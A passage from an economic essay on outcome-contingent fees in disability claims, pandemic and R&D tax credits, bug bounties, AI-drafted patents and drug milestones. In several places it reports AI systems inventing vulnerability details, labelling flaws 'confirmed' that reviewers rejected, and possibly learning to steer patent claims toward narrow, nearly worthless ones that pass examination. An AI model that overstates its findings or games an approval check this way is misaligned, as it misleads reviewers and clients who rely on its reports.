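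The market has also produced bad behavior. Journalists and Congress exposed fraud by particular disability attorneys, and some firms took on very large numbers of cases. Binder & Binder, once the largest for-profit firm in the field, had 47,729 active cases and 288 caseworkers when it filed for bankruptcy in 2014. The fall in judges' approval rates contributed to the bankruptcy.

The study compares having a representative with not having one. Since nearly all the representatives worked for the same contingency fee, it can't show how they would have behaved on a salary or a flat fee. Hoynes and colleagues suspect the fee makes representatives too choosy. Their model implies that a representative expecting the average fee of $3,000 would spend at most about $1,660 on a case. They favor a mix of guaranteed and contingent pay.

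### Tax credits that arrive before the check

A lawyer collects a fee after an opponent gives in, and a disability representative collects one after an examiner or judge approves the claim. In the next two programs, the adviser could often collect after a tax agency had merely processed a form.

Congress created the Employee Retention Credit in March 2020 for employers that kept paying staff during the pandemic. It was worth up to $26,000 per employee over 2020 and 2021. An employer could qualify if its receipts had fallen sharply or if a government order had fully or partly suspended its business. It could still claim the credit years later by amending old payroll tax returns. The meaning of "partly suspended" was open to argument. Promoters advertised heavily and often asked for a share of the refund, sometimes as much as a quarter.

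On a $200,000 refund, a 20% fee is $40,000. If the paperwork costs $1,000, the promoter profits on average from claims with more than a 2.5% chance of payment. The employer signs the return and remains liable if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later demands repayment, so the promoter may carry little of the risk despite being best placed to know the rules.

The IRS had received about 3.6 million claims by September 2023, when it stopped processing new ones because so many looked improper. In June 2024 it announced the results of a review of more than a million unprocessed claims, worth about $86 billion. It found that 10% to 20% showed clear signs of being wrong, 60% to 70% had what it called an unacceptable level of risk, and 10% to 20% looked low-risk.

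These were risk ratings, not findings that the claims were false. They also covered the backlog, which held many of the late claims that aggressive marketing had brought in, so they don't represent the whole program. By August 2024 the IRS had sent 28,000 denials, which it expected to prevent up to $5 billion in improper payments. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, warned that some eligible businesses had received denials too.

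The clearest evidence on the fee comes from an IRS amnesty that let employers settle by returning 80% of a credit they had received by mistake. The IRS chose 80% because many promoters had taken a percentage of the credit as their fee, so their clients never had the full amount. The public lost about as much as the promoter took, and the amnesty itself did not require the promoter to return the fee.

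### Research relief in the United Kingdom

British companies can claim tax relief for research and development, and loss-making ones can receive some of it in cash. Many small companies use advisers who write up the projects in return for a share of the benefit, often between 15% and 30%. To qualify, a project has to seek an advance in science or technology, which is difficult for a tax official to judge from a short description. For years HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, paid most claims first and checked a minority later.

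HMRC first estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6% of the cost of the reliefs in 2020–21. After examining a random sample of that year's claims, it raised the estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion. The figure was 24.4% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies. A random sample is much better evidence than the American risk ratings because it also covers claims that nobody had reason to suspect. The fourfold increase shows how little an agency can learn about false approvals when it mainly examines claims it already distrusts.

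HMRC later hired more compliance staff and began requiring companies to submit details of their projects with every claim, while the government made the small-company scheme less generous. The number of claims fell by roughly a fifth in 2022–23 and a quarter in 2023–24. HMRC's estimate of error and fraud fell from 17.6% of the cost in 2021–22 to 7.8% in 2023–24, though the later figure was partly a projection. The paperwork or the prospect of an inquiry probably deterred some honest companies as well.

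Neither country's figures show the effect of contingency fees, because the official estimates combine claims from companies that paid advisers a percentage, paid them a flat fee or prepared the claims themselves. Vague rules and generous payments would have attracted bad claims under any of these arrangements. A proper test would compare the error rates of similar companies whose advisers charged in different ways.

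### What separates a filter from a flood

The British improvement came while advisers were still free to charge a percentage. The changes were to the chance that somebody would read a claim closely, the work needed to file one and the amount it could bring in. All three also differ between injury lawyers and tax-credit promoters. An injury lawyer faces an opponent who will fight a bad claim, and has to spend thousands of dollars before learning whether there will be a fee. A promoter could file a return for very little money and collect when the refund arrived, sometimes years before an examiner looked at the return.

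Disability claims fall between litigation and tax credits, and they suggest that the check on a claim matters more than the cost of preparing it. A first application is fairly cheap to prepare, yet representatives were selective, and most of the people they helped would have been approved anyway. An examiner would read every file before any money was paid. AI drafting would lower suppliers' costs in all three markets and leave most of the screening of weak claims to the examiner and the insurer's lawyer.

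## Bug bounties and the flood of AI-written reports

In a bug bounty, anyone may look for a security flaw in a program and report it, and the software project pays a reward only if its reviewers confirm the flaw. AI systems now find and write up many of these flaws, which has made reports far cheaper to produce. It also makes bug bounties the clearest market so far in which AI-produced work earns money when a human accepts it.

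The reviewers work for the buyer, so they have good reason to look for flaws in a report, and they may be tempted to reject a valid one to save the reward. That temptation was weak at curl, the best-documented case, because an outside fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid the rewards for years. curl is a free tool and code library for moving data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure* (2026).

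### The curl program

curl started its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programs. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Over nearly seven years the program produced 87 confirmed flaws and paid out just over $100,000, or about $1,150 per flaw.

In the program's first years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities. Some people had always searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever they found, hoping it was a real vulnerability. Those reports were easy to dismiss until AI made bad reports look more convincing. In May 2025, someone reported an attack on the part of curl that handles HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included output from a debugging tool. The function at the center of the report did not exist, and the debugging session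 was fake. Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on it.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) writes that about 20% of the year's submissions to curl by early July 2025 were "AI slop" and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine. He tried making reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. With the confirmed share for 2025 below 5%, curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, where it keeps its code.

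In this market, persuasive but false reports mostly wasted reviewers' time. A fake debugging log can make a flaw look real for an afternoon, but reviewers can read and run the code. Stenberg complains about wasted hours rather than rewards paid for imaginary flaws. Reporters still had a reason to try, since a 5% chance at the average reward was worth about $57 and asking an AI system for a flaw cost almost nothing. Many also seem to have believed what the AI told them.

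### After the money stopped

On February 4 Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference, but a few weeks later he wrote that reports had fallen substantially, perhaps partly because of the move to GitHub. GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed, such as private notes among reviewers, so on March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

When the reports came back, there were more of them and they were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl was receiving reports in April at about double the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Reporters had used AI for nearly all of the reports. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day.

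The next table adds a free scan of curl's code that the AI company Anthropic ran in November, which Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, up to January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Unpaid reports, 2026 | 15–16% | About 43% | About 41% |
| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The middle row is approximate because it combines the April figure for vulnerabilities with a later average for ordinary bugs. curl has also been raising its standard for the least serious vulnerabilities, which lowers the confirmed share even if the reports are as good as before. The fall in reports that identify no real problem is better evidence of a change in quality.

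By November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl that year, almost as many as the bounty had produced over its whole run. Some came from companies that scanned the code themselves. In 2019, by contrast, finding a flaw took skilled people a lot of time, and the rewards encouraged them to spend that time on curl.

### Did the reward cause the flood?

It is hard to tell whether the reward attracted junk and ending it brought back honest reporters, because the reward, the platform and the AI tools all changed within a few weeks. When someone asked on social media what curl had done to get better reports in March, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." The tools had become useful by then. In a May post on the same page as *ignore the slop*, he credits AI scanners with prompting 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight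 to ten months.

Other projects' experience also makes the reward look less important. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, over the four quarters before curl stopped paying. curl's report volume rose sharply, while theirs stayed flat or fell slightly. Someone at Stenberg's February 2026 talk said that their project had never offered a bounty but had still seen a 600% increase in such reports.

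Neither comparison rules out money as a cause. A reward may attract more opportunists to a famous program than to an obscure one, and a 600% rise could start from very few reports. Stenberg still suspects that money explains much of curl's trouble, but says he doesn't know why curl had it worse than others.

Stenberg said reporters marked every report critical because that rating carried the $10,000 reward. Anthropic, which had no reward at stake, rated 44 of its 45 findings low severity and one medium. This difference is weak evidence that money encouraged exaggeration, since a company's scanner and an anonymous bounty hunter also differ in many other ways.

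Some overclaiming continued without bounties. curl's reviewers accepted only five of those 45 findings as vulnerabilities. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after several hours of work the reviewers agreed with one. AI systems are still poor at telling an ordinary bug from a security flaw, so a supplier can overstate its findings without meaning to mislead anyone.

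Node.js could provide a cleaner test of the reward's effect. In spring 2026 the Internet Bug Bounty paused its payouts, and Node.js stopped paying but kept taking reports through HackerOne, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Comparing its reports with those of programs that kept paying over the same months would control for the platform and for improvements in AI. Until someone does that, the most plausible reading is that the reward attracted some of the junk reports in 2025, and that better tools account for most of the improvement in 2026.

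### The work that nobody pays for

A bug bounty pays reporters for confirmed flaws but doesn't charge them for the time reviewers spend on reports that aren't confirmed.

In 2025, three or four members of curl's seven-person security team reviewed each report, and each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it. Some of them had only three hours a week for curl. A report therefore took at least 1.5 hours of work. At that minimum, the team spent about 10 hours on review for each confirmed flaw when 15% of reports were real, and 30 hours when 5% were. If each report had taken four people three hours each, the figure at 5% would have been 240 hours.

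Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000. That is about 9 cents to produce a finding and $36 to check it. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and a sensible team would not read every finding so carefully, but checking the findings would still cost more than producing them even if the team skimmed many of them.

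The example also implies a wage of about $72 an hour. At that rate, curl's cheapest reviews would have cost $720 per confirmed flaw when 15% of reports were real, well below the average reward of $1,150. When only 5% were real, they would have cost $2,160, nearly twice the reward, not including the cost of fixing the flaw.

Better reports haven't reduced the work. Stenberg now estimates that each issue takes hours to days, and says that higher-quality reports take longer. Much of this work is useful, since a real flaw needs a fix and a public advisory, but a small team may not have enough time even for useful work. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that maintainers can run the same AI systems as everyone else, so an outsider's unverified finding is worth little more to them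 than their own tool's output. Maintainers lack people to decide which findings are real.

GitHub and Microsoft tried doing more of that work before sending anything. Their pilot, which Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

curl's maintainers closed the door to vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026 and spent the month on features, documentation and holidays. Stenberg called it possibly their best decision in a long while. Since October 26 they have asked people to report minor flaws in public, in the hope that others will help to assess them.

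Curl's maintainers don't feel able to ignore reports for good. If they refuse to list a genuine vulnerability in the public catalog of known flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. Some reports also describe serious flaws. In September an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner found one of the worst flaws in curl in years and reported it without a bounty. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

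### GitHub and Google change their terms

GitHub runs a bounty for flaws in its own service, and its employees review the reports. It said in spring 2026 that it was receiving many more reports with no working demonstration, or with attacks that proved unworkable when examined. It began requiring proof that an attack works, and offered branded merchandise instead of cash for fixes with little security value. GitHub doesn't object to researchers using AI, provided they check the output first.

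In July, GitHub (2026) split its bug bounty program in two, citing a growing queue and the need to reduce "low-effort and AI-generated reports." Public rewards fell by at least half at every level, according to calculations in The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

| Severity | Public reward from July 27 | Reward for invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
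| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers earn an invitation by reporting one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium or seven low. Someone who reports seven real low-severity flaws collects $1,750 and can then earn $1,000 for the eighth. People without a good enough record on HackerOne get up to four submissions to establish one. These rules favor accuracy over volume, but they underpay a newcomer with one excellent find, who gets $5,000 for a flaw that would earn an invited researcher $20,000. GitHub has not said how many reports it receives or what share are worthless, so it is hard to judge whether such deep cuts were necessary.

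GitHub also has a private channel for reporting flaws to the projects it hosts. The channel pays nothing, though some of the projects offer their own bounties. On October 1, GitHub limited how many new reports an account can file there each day, but it did not publish the limit (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*). Use of the channel had still reached "record scale" by the end of November, according to *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026).

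In March, Google began demanding stronger proof from people reporting flaws in its open-source software because some AI-generated reports contained invented accounts of how to trigger a flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On October 1, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty program, which covers Go and the web framework Angular, among others. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a statement in which Google blamed a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid." Google promised an update in early 2027. It still pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, for which submitters have to provide a fix rather than just claim that a flaw exists.

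Google's description seems to conflict with Stenberg's view that slop had practically disappeared by then. Perhaps Google's rewards kept attracting junk after curl's rewards had ended. But about 85% of curl's "high quality" reports also fail to qualify as vulnerabilities, so two reviewers could describe similar reports very differently. Google has not published a breakdown that would settle the question.

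Google still backs bug bounties in general. It paid a record $17.1 million across its programs in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

### Charging people to report

The obvious remedy is to require a deposit from reporters. Suppose curl still paid its average reward of $1,150 and required a $100 deposit per report, refundable if the flaw was real. A reporter with a 15% chance of success would gain about $88 per report on average, and one with a 5% chance would lose about $38. The forfeited deposits would roughly cover the cheapest reviews. Deposits would also make bans more effective, because banned reporters could no longer start again for free under a new account.

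Stenberg has considered charging reporters a fee several times and prefers to pay no rewards. Collecting small sums from people around the world is complicated, and refunds and disputed charges would give the maintainers more work. He thinks a fee is rather hostile for an open project and would put off some people who had found real flaws. For example, a student in a poor country may well hesitate to risk $100 on a stranger's judgment.

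The size of the fee and refund also matters. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 per report and returning $20 for a real bug. Reporters would need a 50% chance of success to break even, and curl has never confirmed close to half of its reports. Because curl no longer pays bounties, even a fully refundable fee would make reporters risk money for public credit at most.

A fee best deters people who know their report is probably worthless. Someone whose AI system has labeled a critical vulnerability "confirmed" would expect to get the money back, and might pay several times before learning otherwise. Stenberg hasn't ruled out charging a fee in the future.

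## Patent allowance and the definition of success

Patent applicants can keep amending their claims until the examiner agrees, whereas someone who reports a flaw to curl can't change whether the flaw is real after a reviewer objects. This makes patent approval easier to get and weaker evidence that the client has received anything valuable.

A patent application contains a specification, which describes the invention, and claims, which define what the owner could stop others from making or selling. A product generally infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists, so adding a feature to a claim narrows it.

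An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications, and judges whether each claim is new and not obvious. The examiner then sends an office action, a letter that accepts or rejects the claims. The first office action usually rejects at least some of them. The applicant can argue for the claims or amend their wording. The examiner responds with an allowance, which clears the claims to become a patent, or with a final rejection. After a final rejection, the applicant can still appeal or restart the process.

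The law gives the applicant the benefit of the doubt. An examiner who doesn't set out a reason to reject an application has to grant the patent, as Frakes and Wasserman (2014) explain in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*.

### Narrowing a claim until it passes

Suppose a startup invents a bicycle light that gets brighter when a car approaches from behind. The first claim in its patent application covers any bicycle light with a sensor that detects an approaching vehicle and a controller that raises the brightness. The examiner finds an old patent on a motorcycle tail light that does much the same, and rejects the claim as obvious.

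The drafter could add that the light brightens in proportion to the car's speed, a feature riders like and competitors would want to copy. The examiner might accept that after some argument. Or the drafter could add that the light pulses three times a second, has twelve LEDs in a ring and clamps under the saddle. Nobody has published that combination, so the examiner will very likely allow it, but a competitor can then sell the same light with ten LEDs.

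With invented chances and values, and a $12,000 fee that the supplier keeps only if the examiner allows the claim, the choice looks like this:

| Claim | Chance of allowance | Value to client if allowed | Client's average benefit | Supplier's average fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any light that brightens for a car | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,200 |
| Brightens with the car's speed | 50% | $300,000 | $150,000 | $6,000 |
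| Three pulses, twelve LEDs, saddle clamp | 95% | $5,000 | $4,750 | $11,400 |

The client does best with the middle claim and the supplier with the last one, which is worth almost nothing. Allowing the last claim is not a false approval, because the claim is probably valid. The examiner checks for validity, which the drafter improved by adding limits, but doesn't check whether the claim is worth owning.

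A good drafter would often put all three claims in one application and keep the narrow ones as fallbacks, which also protects the client. But if one fallback is enough to earn the fee, the supplier gains nothing more by arguing for the other claims.

The opposite failure is a broad claim that the examiner allows but should have rejected. Suppose the examiner misses the motorcycle patent and allows the first claim. The supplier keeps its fee. Three years later the startup sues a competitor, whose lawyers have far more time to search than the examiner had. They find the motorcycle patent and get the claim invalidated. The startup has wasted the money it spent on the lawsuit, and other manufacturers may have paid for licenses or dropped products because of the invalid claim.

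A supplier paid when a patent is allowed has a reason to search for prior art before filing, since it can then draft claims around whatever the examiner is likely to find. It gains nothing from finding documents the examiner would miss, especially since it would have to disclose any that were material to patentability.

A startup may therefore have a stronger interest in real quality than a visa applicant does, but not every startup will. "Investors and acquirers value issued patents over pending ones," according to Fearn's *Pricing* (2026), the price list of a patent firm that uses AI to draft applications. A founder who mainly wants to show investors a patent may be satisfied with the twelve LEDs until an investor reads the claims.

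### Fearn's refund

Fearn launched in June 2026 with an AI system that turned an inventor's notes into a complete draft patent application for $2,000, and told inventors to take the draft to their own lawyers. Six weeks later it offered to file applications and handle their examination itself. In August the law firm Steptoe reported that Fearn would refund the cost of a non-provisional filing, the kind an examiner reads, if the examiner allowed no claims. On September 23, Hinshelwood (2026) described the same guarantee in *Fearn launches an AI-native patent firm for startups* as putting the firm's drafting fee at risk.

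It is unclear whether Fearn still offers the refund. Its November price list charges $12,000 for a US non-provisional application, including government fees and with credit for any provisional that Fearn filed, but lists no refund. Its home page also advertises fixed prices rather than a guarantee. The firm may have dropped the refund or may now put it only in client contracts.

As Steptoe and Hinshelwood describe the guarantee, Fearn would keep the money if the examiner allowed a single narrow claim. Fearn also charges $2,500 for each response to a US office action, the same amount Manifest Law charges to answer a government request. A client who paid for three responses at November prices would have spent $19,500. If the examiner allowed nothing and Fearn refunded the full $12,000, the client would lose $7,500.

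The two charges create opposing incentives, and neither depends on how much the patent covers. If AI lets the firm write a response for $500, each rejection earns it another $2,000, so it has a mild incentive not to settle for a narrow claim too early. The refund gives it a reason to get some claim allowed before the client gives up. A firm facing a $12,000 refund would do better to write one more response for free, adding enough limits to the claim to satisfy the examiner.

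Fearn's prices still compare well with ordinary practice. Hinshelwood puts the legal fees for a conventional application at $18,000 to $40,000, for 30 to 40 hours of attorney time. A lawyer who bills by the hour is paid even if the patent office allows no claims. A refund also discourages a firm from taking on inventions that have no chance of being patented.

The cost of a guarantee like this depends on how often applications fail. Crouch (2026) reports in *The Real-Time View* that about 75% of the applications resolved in a recent month became patents and that applicants had abandoned the rest. The rate varies a lot with the size of the applicant. For most of January 2026, it was 80% for large entities, 61% for small entities and 40% for micro entities, which get the deepest discount on government fees (Patently-O, *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities*,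 2026). At the 61% rate, guaranteeing a full refund would cost the firm an average of $4,680 per application.

Small applicants may fail more often because their inventions are weaker, their lawyers are worse or they can't afford another response. A firm willing to narrow the claims could probably do much better than 61% without improving anything.

The rate also changes over time. In a separate study, Crouch (2026) finds that 71% of resolved applications filed in 2001 became patents, compared with 59% of those filed in May 2006 and 82% of those filed in early 2020. A supplier offering the same refund on the same work would have paid it more than twice as often on the 2006 applications as on the 2020 ones.

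### How much time examiners have

Examiners spend about 19 hours on an application on average, spread over several years. That has to cover reading it, searching for prior art, writing rejections and answering the applicant's arguments. The number of hours the office allows depends on the technology and on the examiner's pay grade, because it expects senior examiners to work faster. These are some of the allotments that Frakes and Wasserman report:

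| Pay grade | Compound tools (hours) | Artificial intelligence (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to measure the effect of having less time. They followed individual examiners from 2002 to 2012 and compared their decisions before and after each cut in hours. In a later version of the paper, which covers more than a million applications, they find that examiners with less time search less, make fewer obviousness rejections and allow more patents. Obviousness rejections take the longest because the examiner often has to piece several documents together.

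Promotion from GS-7 to GS-14 roughly halves the hours an examiner gets for each application and raises the share of applications allowed by 10 to 19 percentage points, controlling for years of experience. These figures imply that an examiner who allows about 67 of 100 applications with the full hours would allow 77 to 86 with half the hours, so 13% to 22% of the patents allowed in the shorter time would not have been allowed with the full hours.

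An examiner with more time might just be harsher, so the researchers looked for an independent check. The European and Japanese patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. After promotions that cut an examiner's hours, inventors who got US patents were less likely to get patents from those two offices as well. This check is the closest patent equivalent to New Delhi's surprise driving test, and it suggests that many of the extra US patents were of lower quality. The comparison is imperfect because applicants may seek different claims abroad. Promotion to the higher grades also lets examiners make decisions without a senior colleague's approval, though promotions at lower grades cut hours without changing that.

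Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination times would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points (IPWatchdog, *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’*, 2019). They have also proposed limiting repeat applications and replacing the fee that applicants pay when a patent is issued with higher examination fees (The Hamilton Project, 2023).

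Allowance also depends on luck. The office assigns applications largely at random within each technical field, and earlier studies that Frakes and Wasserman cite found that the outcome depends heavily on the examiner. One of them found that examiners with more years of experience allowed more patents. For a supplier paid on allowance, this luck can average out over many applications, but the outcome of one client's application is weak evidence of how well it was drafted.

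Some of the hours have changed since 2012. The USPTO told senators that examiners with the least time began receiving more in October 2019. Its current standard ranges from about 19 to 35 hours, depending on the technology, according to a recent USPTO presentation. But for the fiscal year that began in October 2025, the office raised the output it expects from its most senior examiners from 1.35 to 1.45 times the standard. That leaves them about 13 hours in the fields with the least time and 24 in those with the most. Even the 13 hours is more than a GS-14 examiner had for compound tools in the earlier data.

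JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025) reports that the office also began requiring examiners to meet 100% of their production goals instead of 95%. Supervisors now have to review every office action. Some examiners expect quality to slip, Robertson (2025) reports in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow*. Applicants also get less of the examiner's time. Examiners now receive at most one hour for interviews in each round of examination, however many they hold, according to the law firm Buchalter (2026).

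Examiners had complained about time before these changes. GAO, Congress's auditor, held focus groups with nearly 50 examiners for *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025). Examiners received bonuses for output and timeliness but none for quality, according to Patent Progress' *GAO report confirms systemic patent quality issues at USPTO* (2025). An allowance also takes less writing than even a weak rejection, so examiners' incentives can favor the answer the supplier wants.

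### AI-drafted applications and AI searches

Length alone can persuade examiners who are short of time, because reading each extra page takes minutes they could have spent searching. McLauchlan (2026), in *NLPatent rebrands to Clerq to meet growing demand for patent automation*, quotes the patent software executive Stephanie Curcio as saying that AI has turned three or four pages into 20 or 30. Curcio sells software for dealing with long documents, and her figures are an impression rather than a measurement.

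The totals don't yet show a surge in patent applications. US applications fell 9% in 2025, to their lowest level since 2019, according to the patent data company IFI CLAIMS. But most applications become public only 18 months after filing, so counts of published applications would miss many that people have drafted with the latest AI systems.

*Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (Chai, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares 80 patents from before ChatGPT with 80 AI-written specifications for the same inventions. The human drafts mostly had surface errors such as typos, while the AI drafts had more structural defects, such as descriptions that didn't match the drawings. The researchers work for Patsnap, which sells patent-drafting software, so they had little commercial reason to make AI look bad. Newer systems may do better, however. The comparison also can't show whether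 AI writes claims that are too narrow, because the researchers gave the AI tools the claims to work from.

The University of Southern California's licensing office, the USC Stevens Center, warns in *AI in Patent Drafting and Prosecution* that AI systems may suggest amendments that make allowance more likely but leave the claims with no commercial value. In the center's experience, AI-written claims tend to be either so narrow that competitors can avoid them or so broad that the specification doesn't support them. The center bases this partly on conversations with its outside law firms, which have an obvious interest in the conclusion, and it gives no error rates. It also says that AI has already cut some of its costs.

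A human drafter paid on allowance would have the same reason to suggest the twelve LEDs. AI makes it easier to try many such amendments, and a system tuned to past allowances could learn to favor them.

The patent office has also begun using AI, in a pilot program called ASAP! that searches for prior art before an examiner takes up the application. By mid-April 2026 applicants had filed only 169 petitions to join, and the office had granted 76, against a target of at least 3,200, according to Nixon Peabody's *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* (2026). The office had charged a petition fee until less than a month before that count, which may explain some of the low demand.

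The office's director says it is also "steadily releasing robust AI tools" to examiners. Frakes and Wasserman found that rushed examiners search less, so a good search tool could make up for some of the time they lack. It would not prevent the narrow claim in the bicycle example, and would probably help the drafter arrive at that claim sooner.

### The person who signs

A human has to sign almost everything an applicant files at the patent office. Under a federal rule, 37 C.F.R. § 11.18, whoever submits a document certifies that it rests on an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances. The office's 2024 guidance allows applicants to draft with AI and imposes no general duty to disclose it, as Steptoe explains. But an AI system can't sign, and a signer who just trusts the AI to be right hasn't made a reasonable inquiry. The same duty of inquiry applies to inventors who file for themselves.

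One problem the signer needs to catch, according to the guidance, is that AI may add versions of an invention that the inventors never thought of. In the bicycle application, it might describe a light that uses a camera instead of radar. Such additions are useful to a drafter, who can draw on them for later amendments. But if the startup then claims the camera version, someone may ask who invented it and whether the specification explains how to make it. The patent office's file may contain no sign that AI was involved, so these questions may first come up years later, when an opponent's lawyer asks the signer under oath how the application was written.

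Steptoe searched the office's public register and found one practitioner at Fearn's legal arm, a patent agent. The rules allow patent agents to do this work without being attorneys. Colleagues can do much of the checking, and the firm may have added signers since. But if one person signed 300 applications a year, they would have less than seven hours for each in a 2,000-hour working year. Like any human review, a serious inquiry discourages worthless applications by adding to their cost. It is also the obvious place for a firm to save money, because an examiner can't easily see how thorough it was.

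Even a conscientious signer wouldn't stop the twelve-LED claim, since everything in it is true.

### Paying for more than one allowed claim

A contract could tie the fee to the scope of the patent. Suppose the startup agrees to pay $12,000 if the examiner allows the broadest bicycle claim, $9,000 for the claim that depends on the car's speed and $1,000 for the twelve LEDs. With the chances in the table, the supplier's average fee is $1,200, $4,500 or $950, so the supplier now prefers the speed claim, which is also best for the client.

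The list is hard to write because nobody knows at the start what prior art the examiner will find or what wording will get around it. The parties could commission a search first, which costs $2,000 at Fearn, or ask an independent patent attorney to judge the final claims. Counting words would be cheaper, since longer claims are usually narrower, but a drafter could shorten a claim without broadening it. Paying for scope also rewards the supplier for getting a broad claim past a tired examiner, which makes the second kind of failure more likely.

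Requiring the client to approve each amendment would be simpler. This works if the client understands how much adding a word like "twelve" to a claim can reduce the patent's value. But a client who understands this might refuse a reasonable amendment in order to claim the refund.

Surviving a legal challenge is a better test of a patent's validity than allowance. A competitor can ask the patent office to reconsider a patent through inter partes review, and the office chooses which requests to take up. It took up about 65% of them in October 2024 and 37% in February 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). The office still has to decide the cases it takes, so these figures don't show how many patents are invalid. The rate fell as the office changed its policy, partly by giving its director control over which cases to hear, according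 to JD Supra's *2025 Post-Grant Annual Report*. A supplier paid only if its patents survived would therefore have been much less likely to lose its fee in 2026, even if its drafting had not improved.

Challenged patents aren't typical either. Competitors spend money attacking patents that get in their way, so the share of challenged patents found invalid is a poor guide to how many of the rest are invalid. Nobody would challenge the twelve-LED patent, so it would survive, and a supplier paid for survival would collect the whole fee.

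A grant from the European or Japanese patent office would be a second opinion that doesn't depend on a lawsuit. But Fearn charges $8,000 for each foreign country, and a claim narrow enough to be allowed in the United States may well be allowed abroad for the same reason.

Licensing income comes closest to what many patent owners want, since a company usually won't pay for a patent it can easily avoid. But the money can take years and depends on much besides the drafting. The USC center says its main obstacles are finding a company to take a chance on early technology and producing data that show the technology works. A drafter paid from royalties could write an excellent patent and earn nothing because the experiments failed. And a startup that wants its patent only to keep competitors away might never license it.

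## Regulatory clearance and reviewers paid by the applicant

Unlike a patent, a regulator's approval is usually required to sell a drug, so a lot of money in the drug industry depends on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges about $4.7 million to review a new drug application with clinical data in fiscal 2026. The applicant owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and no other agency can clear the drug for the US market. The fee therefore gives the FDA little reason to approve the drug, even though the applicant pays it.

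### Milestones and contingent value rights

Small biotech companies often license a drug to a larger partner in return for milestone payments, fixed sums due when the drug reaches a stage such as approval or the start of its last trial. In a takeover, the buyer can make a similar promise, called a contingent value right, to pay the target's shareholders extra if a named event happens later.

When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it gave Celgene's shareholders a right to $9 a share if the FDA approved three experimental treatments on time. Two had to win approval by the end of 2020 and the third by the end of March 2021. The FDA approved all three, but it approved one, the cancer therapy liso-cel, 36 days late, so the shareholders received nothing and Bristol-Myers Squibb kept more than $6 billion.

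The shareholders' trustee sued, alleging that Bristol-Myers Squibb had been too slow in seeking approval. The company denied it, and the pandemic had delayed the FDA's inspection of a factory. Whoever is right, the contract made the company responsible for winning approvals that would require it to pay, which gave it a reason to delay. A supplier paid on approval has the opposite incentive. The quality of the treatments did not affect the payment, since all three met the FDA's standard.

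Incentives also depend on the stage at which a milestone payment is due. Suppose a biotech company will receive $20 million when a drug enters its last trial and another $100 million if the drug is approved, but privately believes it has only a 10% chance of approval. Starting the trial earns the company $20 million, while the chance of approval adds an expected $10 million. The company would therefore gain from persuading its partner to start a trial that will probably fail. But the partner usually pays for the trial, so it has good reason to examine the data carefully first.

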